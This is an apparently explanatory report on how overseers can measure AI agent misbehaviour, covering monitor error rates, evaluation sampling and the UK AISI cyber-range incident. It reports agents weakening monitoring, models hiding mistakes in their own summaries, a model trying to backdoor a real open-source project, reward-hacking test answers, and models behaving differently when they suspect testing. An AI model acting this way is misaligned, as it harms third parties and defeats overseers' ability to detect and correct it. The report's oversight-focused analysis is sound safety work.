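Apollo's agreement with OpenAI restricts this kind of evidence. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Independent confirmation is good practice anyway, and Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But an employee who wants to report a manager probably won't if the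 company has to be involved.

OpenAI staff have long complained of a fear of speaking up. In 2024, current and former employees wrote an open letter about the lack of whistleblower protections in the AI industry, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. The dispute intensified on 8 October 2026, when three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, published a letter about their dismissal the week before.

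Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with METR, a reason it gave him only verbally and without details. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in a post printed in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any intellectual property. He called the firings "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

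OpenAI said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said that the breach of trust went beyond what their letter described. It denied that the decision was related to raising safety concerns, and said it remained committed to embedded assessors.

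Neither side has published evidence that settles the matter. The researchers say the firings have made former colleagues afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because the remaining staff don't know exactly what is allowed. Assessors who arrived in November should therefore not assume that an employee who reports no problems has seen none, since the employee may have decided it is safer not to mention them.

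### Comparing one developer with another

METR staff spent three weeks testing agent monitoring at Anthropic and three weeks at OpenAI in the same year, and found weaknesses at both. An overseer can't tell from these results which company monitors its agents better, because one person did the work at Anthropic and two did it at OpenAI, on different systems and with different rules for publication. If testers found twice as many weaknesses at one company, it might only be because they spent twice as many hours searching there.

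A fair comparison of developers would need a shared protocol, agreed before anyone starts. The assessors would spend the same number of hours at each developer, plant the same set of breaches, score the results on one scale and apply the same redaction rules. They would also have to visit the developers at about the same time, since one assessed in March could have replaced its monitors before the assessors reached its competitor in July.

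## Continuous monitoring of agents and computing power

Six assessors working full time could read about 1% of the hypothetical developer's agent sessions in a month. An automated monitor, usually another AI model, can scan nearly all of them, including sessions in which agents do real work and may fail in ways that nobody tested for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when staff began limited use of a model trained for long tasks, they saw new kinds of failure that the company's earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access to the model.

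### From a session to a confirmed case

To turn a session into evidence, the developer's systems log it, a monitor scans the log and may raise a flag, and a reviewer confirms or dismisses the flag. Suppose 100 of the hypothetical developer's 1,000,000 sessions in a month are harmful. Its monitor has a sensitivity of 80% and a *false-positive rate*, the share of harmless sessions it wrongly flags, of 0.1%.

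The table compares a month in which every step is complete with one that has gaps. In the month with gaps, 5% of sessions leave no log, the monitor skips another 5%, and reviewers check only half of the flags.

| Stage | Sessions, no gaps | Harmful ones | Sessions, with gaps | Harmful ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| Logged | 1,000,000 | 100 | 950,000 | 95 |
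| Scanned | 1,000,000 | 100 | 900,000 | 90 |
| Flagged | 1,080 | 80 | 972 | 72 |
| Reviewed | 1,080 | 80 | 486 | 36 |

Even without gaps, the developer finds only 80 of the 100 harmful sessions, so scanning every session does not detect all misbehaviour. With the gaps, it finds 36.

The gaps in the table affect harmful and harmless sessions equally, but real gaps may not. Security tests account for 0.17% of the hypothetical developer's yearly sessions but 2,000 of its 2,400 breaches. A monitor that skipped only those tests would cover 99.8% of sessions but just 17% of breaches. OpenAI had a similar gap. Charnock and colleagues report that, by the company's own account, less than 0.1% of its internal agent traffic went unmonitored. Yet the monitors that read models' reasoning did not run on the security tests in which agents attacked Hugging Face.

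It also matters which monitor scanned a session. The most capable monitors are expensive, so developers often run cheap ones on most sessions and reserve the stronger ones for sessions they consider risky. If the sorting rule classifies a dangerous session as low-risk, only a cheap monitor scans it.

Cases can also be lost after the monitor flags them, because some systems filter the flags before anyone reviews them. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic says it has not extensively evaluated the summarising and human-review stages of its monitoring, and that it occasionally changes filters without checking how many real cases the new ones filter out.

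Developers can also be slow to discover incidents. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* reports that OpenAI took 22 days to discover one incident, from 18 July to 9 August 2026, and ten days to discover another. Agents have also sometimes disabled or evaded monitoring, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reported in October.

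A monitor that has stopped working raises no flags, so its output looks the same as that of a working monitor in a month without misbehaviour. Staff can distinguish the two by planting known harmful sessions every day. If they plant ten a day, a monitor with 80% sensitivity would miss all ten about once in ten million days, so a day without any flags almost certainly means that something is broken.

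### What a flag is worth

In the month without gaps, the monitor flags 80 of the 100 harmful sessions. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones, so the share of flags that are real is

$$\frac{80}{80 + 1{,}000} \approx 7\%$$

Harmless sessions outnumber harmful ones by about 10,000 to 1, so even a very low error rate produces many more false flags than real ones. Where harm is common, a much larger share of the same monitor's flags would be real. In a set of 1,000 security tests with 100 harmful sessions, it would flag 80 of those and about one of the other 900, so 99% of its flags would be real. A board that sees only the share of real flags therefore can't tell whether a high figure reflects a good monitor or frequent misbehaviour.

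OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for companies that build products on its models, similarly warns that a flag means somebody should review the agent's actions but does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions.

Reviewing all 1,080 flags at five minutes each takes 90 hours, and reviewers make mistakes. If they recognise every real case but wrongly confirm 2% of the false flags, they add 20 false cases to the 80 real ones. The total of 100 would happen to be the correct count, but a fifth of the sessions on the list would be harmless.

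A second monitor can reduce the number of flags reviewers must read. If it dismisses 90% of the false flags and 10% of the real ones, reviewers have about 172 flags to read, 42% of them real, but the developer misses eight more harmful sessions.

### Estimating the total from the flags

An analyst can estimate the number of harmful sessions without reviewing any flags, if both error rates are known. The usual method is the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Call the share of sessions flagged *q*, the sensitivity *s*, the false-positive rate *f* and the true share of harmful sessions *π*. The flags come from both harmful and harmless sessions:

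$$q = \pi s + (1-\pi) f$$

Solving for *π* gives the correction:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

The hypothetical developer's monitor flags 0.108% of sessions, so the estimate is (0.108% − 0.1%) / (80% − 0.1%), or 0.01%. That is 100 sessions in a million, which matches the true number in the example.

A small error in the assumed false-positive rate can change the estimate greatly because nearly all the flags are false. If the true rate is 0.1% but the analyst assumes 0.09%, the estimate rises to about 225 harmful sessions, more than double the true number. If the analyst assumes 0.11%, the estimate is minus 25. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the analyst assumes a sensitivity of 70% when it is really 80%, the estimate is 114.

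Few developers could measure a monitor's false-positive rate to within 0.01 percentage points. To do so with 95% confidence, an analyst would need to run the monitor on about 384,000 sessions that someone had already confirmed were harmless. Reading those sessions to confirm this would take 32,000 hours at five minutes each.

When harm is this rare, reviewing only the flagged sessions takes much less time. After 90 hours, the reviewers have confirmed 80 harmful sessions. Dividing by the sensitivity, the share of harmful sessions that get flagged, of 80% gives an estimated total of 100. The false-positive rate doesn't affect this estimate if the reviewers judge correctly, but an error in the sensitivity does. If the sensitivity is really 40%, the same 80 cases imply 200 harmful sessions.

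A developer can measure a monitor's sensitivity, the share of cases it catches, by planting known cases, but the result depends on how hard those cases are to spot. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic's training monitors reliably detected about 90% of known *reward hacks*, tricks that earn a model its reward in training without doing the task properly. In a harsher stress test, about 40% of the hacks scored below the monitor's severity threshold, although Anthropic considers that test unrealistically adversarial. METR found that monitors caught 52% of cases on average without access to the agent's reasoning and 80% with it. At 52% sensitivity, 80 confirmed cases would imply about 154 in total.

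Sensitivity may also change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports tests of how well models can shape their written reasoning on request, for example by avoiding certain words. A model that is good at this might hide its plans from a monitor that reads its reasoning. With reasoning about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) long, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. These rates are still low, but a developer should measure sensitivity again for each new model. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites later OpenAI research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

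### Reading sessions that raised no flag

Planted cases measure how well a monitor detects the kinds of misbehaviour that staff already know about. To find other kinds, somebody has to read sessions that the monitor passed. In the month without gaps, the monitor passed 998,920 sessions, including the 20 harmful ones.

Suppose an assessor draws 3,000 unflagged sessions at random, spends 250 hours reading them and finds nothing wrong. By the rule of three, up to 0.1% of the unflagged sessions could still be harmful, which is about 1,000 missed cases. Including the 80 confirmed cases, the month could have had anywhere from 80 to about 1,080 harmful sessions, so the monitor's sensitivity could be as low as 7%. To bring the limit down to 100 missed cases, the assessor would need about 30,000 clean sessions, or 2,500 hours of reading.

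The assessor can find more harmful sessions for the same effort by concentrating on suspicious ones. OpenAI's LASER method combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth evaluating. The assessor can also use the monitor's own scores to choose which sessions to read. Suppose 10,000 unflagged sessions scored just below the threshold for a flag. If the assessor reads a random 2,000 of them and finds 3 harmful ones, the best estimate is that the group contains 15 harmful sessions.

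But that leaves only 1,000 of the 3,000 readings for the other 988,920 unflagged sessions. Even if all 1,000 are clean, the rest could still include nearly 3,000 harmful sessions. Concentrating the search on suspicious sessions gives engineers more examples of what the monitor missed, which helps them improve it, but the assessor can rule out less misbehaviour elsewhere. An assessor who read only suspicious sessions could not put any upper limit on how many of the others were harmful.

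### What developers have published

The figures that developers have published cover different parts of the process.

| Published figure | What it describes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 moderate alerts and none at the highest severity | Tens of millions of OpenAI's internal coding sessions over five months | Confirmed cases outside planned tests; sensitivity |
| 2.15% and 0.27% | Monitored summaries in the training of two OpenAI models | Number of summaries; both error rates |
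| About 90% detected | Known reward hacks in a test of Anthropic's training monitors | Hacks that nobody knows about |
| 8.6 in 100,000 | Simulated ChatGPT replies that a grader would count as harassment | The grader's false-positive rate |

The fullest account concerns OpenAI's internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that many of the roughly 1,000 moderate alerts came from staff deliberately testing the system. If there were 20 million sessions, that is one alert per 20,000 sessions. The rate of real misbehaviour could be lower because of the tests and false alarms, or higher because of missed cases.

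The highest severity level is for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. Finding no cases in 20 million sessions would support an upper limit of about 4 cases per 20 million sessions if the monitor detected 80% of them. If it detected only 1% of skilled schemers, the limit would be 300. OpenAI has not shown which detection rate is closer to the truth, and it may have no confirmed cases of real scheming to test the monitor on.

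OpenAI also says that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported, along with others they had not. This is useful evidence about sensitivity, since employees found the reported cases without the monitor. But if there were 30 reports, the monitor could still miss nearly 10% of such cases. Employees also tend to notice conspicuous misbehaviour, which is presumably easier for a monitor to detect too.

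According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI responded to the Hugging Face attack by extending monitoring to training runs and tests in which sufficiently capable models use tools. OpenAI later announced "universal monitoring of full trajectories", including the models' reasoning, for its internal work with GPT-6 Astra and similar models. If the company achieves this, it would close the coverage gap that mattered in July, but it would not change how many cases the monitors miss in the sessions they scan.

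Models write summaries so that they can continue long tasks. During training, some of these summaries included instructions for the model to hide mistakes or misbehaviour when it continued. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected this in 2.15% of monitored summaries for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.27% for GPT-6 Astra. The eightfold drop probably reflects some real improvement, because worse detection could explain all of it only if the monitor's sensitivity had fallen from, say, 80% to 10%. But a smaller fall in sensitivity could explain part of the drop, and Charnock and colleagues note that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 at controlling its written reasoning.

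OpenAI's harassment figure is a forecast of product use. The company randomly sampled past ChatGPT conversations, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic grader to label the replies. It sampled only text conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The results therefore may not hold for people who opted out, some of whom may have something to hide.

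The Rogan–Gladen problem affects this estimate too. If the grader wrongly flags 5 harmless replies in 100,000, more than half of the 8.6 are false positives. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and it compares simulations of two models to remove errors they share. Those errors cancel in the difference between the two rates, but not in their ratio. OpenAI estimated that disallowed sexual content would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07%. If the grader wrongly flagged 0.04% of replies from each model, the real rate would have tripled, from 0.01% to 0.03%.

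OpenAI's monitoring of customers' own agents depends on how their software connects to its models. According to OpenAI's guide, this monitoring covers requests made through the Responses interface but not those made through Chat Completions. The number of alerts could therefore rise simply because customers switched interfaces. Some alerts give no reason, including some for customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, and alerts are not a complete audit history, according to the guide.

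Some developers use summaries to study how people use their products, so that analysts don't have to read private conversations. In Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, a model summarises each conversation without personal details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts see descriptions of the groups. The system leaves out groups that are too small, to protect individuals.

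This method works well for learning a model's common uses, but it can hide rare misconduct. If the hypothetical developer left out groups of fewer than 500 sessions, all 100 harmful sessions could be missing from the results. An overseer looking for rare harm would need a separate search, though the developer could still hand over only counts and redacted examples.

### Measuring computing power from outside

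All these figures come from developers, but outsiders can estimate a developer's computing power without its help. Suppose satellite images show 120 cooling units at the hypothetical developer's main data centre, each able to remove about 1.4 megawatts of heat. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so if 20 of the units are spares, the site can use about 140 megawatts. Outsiders can check this estimate against permits for substations and backup generators.

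If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, the site holds about 100,000 chips. If the true figure is between 1.2 and 2 kilowatts, the site holds between 70,000 and 117,000. Chip makers' sales figures and customs records can narrow that range, but they omit smuggled chips and include chips still in a warehouse.

The number of chips limits how much training a developer can do. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, each of which can perform at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second and runs at 40% of that speed during training. The site would need about 29 days to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount of training above which California's SB 53 treats a model as a frontier model. It could therefore complete at most 12 such runs in a year.

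A data centre might also have completed no large training runs, because developers can use the same chips to answer customers' questions or run thousands of small experiments. During a large training run, a site's electricity demand swings sharply as thousands of chips start and stop together. Second-by-second readings from its electricity meter might therefore distinguish training from customer use, but satellite images can't. Developers also rent chips in other companies' data centres, where images don't show who is using the chips.

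Estimates like these are most useful for checking promises about scale. Charnock and colleagues mention that overseers may have to verify *pacing commitments*, under which developers would limit how fast they advance. A developer that had promised not to expand could hardly hide a new building with 100 cooling units.

Measurements taken from outside a site show almost nothing about how the agents or the people overseeing them behave. Even if each of the 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack had needed a whole chip, they would have used only 0.7% of the hypothetical site's capacity, or about 1 megawatt. A warm afternoon could change the cooling load by more than that. The site's electricity use also does not depend on whether agents follow their instructions or whether anyone reviews the monitor's flags.

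*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes randomly checking chips for saved traces of training, which would provide more detail. To perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations within 90 days, the hypothetical developer would need about 32,000 of its 100,000 chips. If each of those chips kept a trace, inspectors would have a 90% chance of detecting the run by examining six chips. For the same chance of detecting a run a hundredth of that size, they would need to examine about 720.

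These checks are still a proposal, and they depend on a complete list of chips. They are designed to find undeclared training runs, but a model from a properly declared run can still break its limits.

Inside the company, records of computing use can help an assessor find sessions that no monitor scanned. The hypothetical site provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If logged work accounts for 98% of them, the remaining 2% is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all month, more than enough for 700 agents. The gap may only reflect idle time and failed jobs, but the assessor knows how many chip-hours to ask about. This method requires good records, and Charnock and colleagues report that METR found developers vary in how thoroughly they track their internal computing use.

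## Model tests as samples of behaviour

Monitoring and computing records cover only what agents have already done. To find out what a model would do in a situation that has not yet come up, testers have to create that situation. In such a test, called an *evaluation*, testers give a model a set of tasks and score how it handles them. An evaluation is also a sample, because testers see only a little of what the model could do.

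### Tasks, runs and conditions

Testers sample at three levels. They choose tasks from a larger domain, such as all the office work that agents do. They run each task several times, because a model seldom acts exactly the same way twice. They also run the tasks under particular conditions, including the agent's tools, instructions, safety filters and time limit.

Suppose the hypothetical developer writes 40 office tasks and runs each one 10 times. The agent breaks its limits in 20 of the 400 runs, or 5%. An ordinary confidence interval, which treats the 400 runs as independent, is 3.1% to 7.6%. It accounts for chance variation between runs but not for the choice of tasks. If all 20 breaches came from two tasks on which the agent broke its limits every time, the developer has found a problem with 2 tasks out of 40. The interval for new tasks of the same kind is then 0.6% to 17%, and running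 the same 40 tasks another hundred times would not narrow it.

Even the wider interval is calculated as if the 40 tasks were drawn at random from the domain. Nobody has a list of all office tasks to draw from, so test writers create ones that seem instructive or are easy to score, which makes the 40 tasks a purposive sample.

The error bars don't account for how results might change under different test conditions. All 400 runs used the same tools and instructions, so they sample only one set of conditions. If the agent had internet access in the test but won't have it in use, repeating the same test won't show how that difference affects its behaviour.

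### The 122 runs at the UK AI Security Institute

On 28 July 2026, a security alert at UK AISI showed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had been testing seven models on two *cyber ranges*, simulated company networks that an agent tries to break into. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents had taken a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

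In the worst case, Mythos 5, a model Anthropic restricts to approved cybersecurity users, spent 34 hours trying to get malicious code into a real open-source project, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It used a second account to vouch for the code. The project's maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI has found no resulting harm.

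Ten of 122 runs is 8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised action | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 7% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4% to 15% |

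The 8% share depends on how many runs each model got. UK AISI chose the runs to compare an existing cyber range with a new one, not to represent how people use models, and more than a third of them went to Mythos 5. If each of the seven models had been given the same number of runs and had behaved as it did here, the share would have been about 3%. The rows are also hard to compare with one another because, as The Hacker News notes, UK AISI has not established that Mythos 5 and Sol ran under matching conditions.

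The conditions also differed greatly from ordinary use. The agents had a hard hacking task and open internet access, and UK AISI had switched off the developers' *cyber classifiers*, the filters that block dangerous hacking. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but agents in other runs misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

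The interval is probably too narrow even for this exercise, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort, so dividing 19 by 122 would be even more misleading.

UK AISI reviewed all 122 runs, so its count is complete. But it looked closely at this exercise because an alarm had gone off, and exercises chosen for that reason will tend to have higher rates of misbehaviour than others. The institute has since scanned around 40,000 older test transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A count from that larger set would better indicate how often agents misbehave in its tests, though not in ordinary use.

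### How the conditions change the rate

Two follow-up studies produced much higher rates for Mythos 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) put models into 100 simulated security challenges, each beginning with a summary of earlier failed attempts. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the July transcript from one point, and that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

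These figures don't contradict the 21% from the original exercise. The replays started when the agent was already well on its way to an attack, and the simulated challenges started after the obvious approaches had failed. The three studies also counted slightly different things. Mythos 5 has no single attack rate, so an overseer asking for one would need to specify the conditions.

Testers can learn which conditions matter by changing them one at a time. Agents on long tasks work from summaries of their earlier work, so Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary from the July attack and let the model continue with simulated tools. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Mythos 5 still attacked in every run with all 16 included, but when the researchers asked it directly, it usually said that an attack would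 harm a real person and was out of scope.

Adding a section to the summary that said "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced the attacks to 3 in 25 runs (12%, with an interval of 3% to 31%). In this setting, an explicit ban worked far better than evidence of harm, but it was not reliable. The experiment also shows that asking a model what is acceptable is a poor substitute for observing what it does.

### Too few long tasks and disputed scores

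METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the time a skilled person would need for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Its suite has 228 software tasks, but only 5 of them would take a person 16 hours or longer. At 95% confidence, a model that solved all five could still fail as many as 45% of such tasks, and a model that solved three could have a success rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. Both calculations treat the five tasks as a random sample of all long software tasks, although they were not drawn at random.

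Scoring can matter even more than the supply of tasks. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
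| Count as failures, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The interval under the standard rule contains neither of the other two estimates, because an error bar covers only the uncertainty that remains after the tester chooses a scoring rule. Leaving out the disputed attempts is not a neutral compromise, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks, where it already had the least.

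The standard rule makes sense for a board that wants to know how much honest work a model can do. It could mislead a regulator worried about agents breaking out of tests, because finding a hidden answer counts as a failure under this rule even though it takes skill. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that Sol was not far beyond other models partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

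### Forecasting failures that no test run produced

A test of 1,000 queries that finds no failures can't rule out a failure that happens once in 100,000 queries. Researchers can learn more from the same queries by measuring how likely each one is to produce the harmful behaviour if it is sent again. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* calls this the *elicitation probability*. For some harms, researchers can calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each word of a harmful answer, without waiting for the model to give that answer.

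The highest elicitation probability in a set of queries rises as the set grows, and it does so in a fairly regular way. Let *Q*(*n*) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. The method assumes that, for large *n*,

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

where *C* and *k* are constants that the researchers fit to the ten riskiest queries in the test. In an invented example, one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10<sup>−5</sup>, and one in 1,000 has one above 10<sup>−3</sup>. The exponent has shrunk from 5 to 3, or by a factor of 0.6, while *n* grew tenfold. Two more tenfold steps shrink it to 1.8 and then to about 1.1. The riskiest query in 100,000 would therefore succeed about 8% of the time, although the tester may never have seen a harmful answer.

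When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a broader set of trials predicting the single riskiest query, 72% of forecasts were that close. About a third of those forecasts were too low, compared with 72% of forecasts from a simpler method. Forecasts that are too low are more harmful than ones that are too high, because they make a model look safer than it is.

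The main assumption is that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. This was true in the experiment because a model wrote both sets from the same instructions, but real users invent attacks that no tester has tried. The fit also uses only ten queries, so one or two unusual ones can shift the forecast a lot. The researchers tested Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and their base versions on single questions, which is quite different from testing an agent that works for 34 hours.

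*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts with a related method, but on an easier test. It paraphrased each of 309 harmful requests 25 times and used a random 30% of the resulting 7,725 prompts to predict the risk from the other 70%. Nearly every request would have had paraphrases in both sets, so the test mostly covered new wordings of familiar requests. The forecasts also extrapolated only to a set little more than twice as large. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of precisely estimating the probability of one rare event, and suggests using its estimates as inputs to forecasts like these.

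### Tests built from real conversations

OpenAI forecasts how a new ChatGPT model will behave by having it rewrite the last reply in real past conversations, which avoids most of the guesswork about what users will ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared such forecasts with what models did after release, using about 1.3 million conversations from four releases of GPT-5-series models.

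Among all the tracked kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual test, made of prompts that had caused trouble before, covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. For those categories, the forecasts got the direction right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test. The gap makes sense because prompts chosen for their difficulty are a purposive sample, and a model can improve on them without improving on everyday prompts.

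Predicted and actual rates were also closely correlated, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is partly to be expected, because common problems tend to stay common and rare ones rare whichever model is in use. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would not change did nearly as well. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories overall, and in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially.

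The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned a trick OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test environment and the real one, such as tools that behave differently. They calculate that without those differences, their worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Sampling more conversations would not have removed the errors these differences caused.

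Their main study also left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so it provides little evidence about agents at work. The method also cannot measure anything rarer than about one case in 200,000 messages, according to The Daily Pac's *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026). In a service that handles 100 million messages a day, a failure at that rate would happen 500 times a day. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the approach loses precision for very rare events. To estimate the rate of rarer failures, an overseer has to extrapolate, which assumes that the queries stay the same.

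Outside evaluators usually can't access private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats, and found that its predictions were weaker but still informative.

### Models that recognise a test

Real conversations also have the advantage that models suspected a test in them about as rarely as they do in actual use. Artificial scenarios are easier for models to recognise as tests. The table shows how the eight models behaved in the 100 simulated challenges run by Järviniemi and colleagues, and the main reason each model gave in its written reasoning when it did not go through with an attack.

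| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
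| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A model's recognition that it is being tested can bias such results in either direction. If it works out that its targets are simulated, it may attack more freely than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated. A model that suspects a test of its conduct may instead behave better than usual, which leads the test to understate the danger.

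The second bias makes Anthropic's apparent progress hard to interpret. Attack attempts fell from 60% with Mythos 5 to 1% or less with Opus 5 and later models. But the possibility of being tested on its conduct came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, and it came up much more often with the later models. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop to better behaviour. The written reasoning also may not show all of a model's suspicion. When asked afterwards what the exercise was for, Mythos 5 identified it as a test of its conduct 45% of the time, though the question itself may have prompted some of those answers.

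Astra's 32% matters even though the model reasoned, correctly, that its targets were fake. In July, Mythos 5 reasoned the same way about targets who were real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the test a simulation. METR took some comfort from Sol's fairly open cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it.

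### Why a negative result is weaker

A model can also fail a test it is capable of passing, for example because the testers gave it poor tools, unclear instructions or too little time. This problem is known as *under-elicitation*. In UK AISI's first evaluation of Mythos Preview, the model could not complete a cyber range called Cooling Tower. But its performance was still improving when it reached the budget of 100 million tokens, according to AppSec Adventures' *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), so the testers had not yet found its limit.

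ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reported that a newer version of the model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts about a month later. The model had changed, so more effort alone does not explain the success, and luck could also have contributed. If the first evaluation had also made ten attempts, ten failures would have been compatible with a success rate of up to 26%.

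These ranges have no active defenders, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. The successes do show that the newer version can complete Cooling Tower under the test's conditions. One success is enough to show that a model *can* do something, provided somebody has checked that the model solved the task and did not trick the scorer.

A claim about how often a model does something needs to include the tasks, the runs and the conditions. "Mythos 5 took an unauthorised action in 9 of 43 runs, on two cyber ranges, with open internet access and no cyber classifiers" is sound because it has all three. Without the conditions, readers will assume their own, usually those of ordinary use.

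A claim that a model can't or won't do something is the hardest to support, because a score of 0% can have several explanations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0% in the simulated challenges. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, so it might attack if an attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly cited scope and harm, but it may have behaved well because it suspected a test. A follow-up test for GPT-5.5 would need fewer obstacles, while one for Opus 5.5 would need to be harder to recognise as a test.

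Some behaviour may also take longer to emerge than a test lasts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a 24-hour review before wider internal use, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, during monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. When a test finds no concerning behaviour, an overseer should therefore ask how long each run lasted, whether scores were still rising when the budget ran out, how often the model suspected it was being tested, and what stopped it in the runs where it considered an attack.

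## Keeping evidence current and combining methods

A test measures one version of a model at the time of testing. When an overseer reads the result, the developer may already be using another model, with new tools and a new monitor.

### How fast models change

METR originally found that its time horizon doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about METR's 2026 update, put the newer pace at about tenfold a year. UK AISI and Anthropic later estimated a doubling time of about four months. If that holds, an auditor who returns after a year will find models that can handle tasks about eight times as long.

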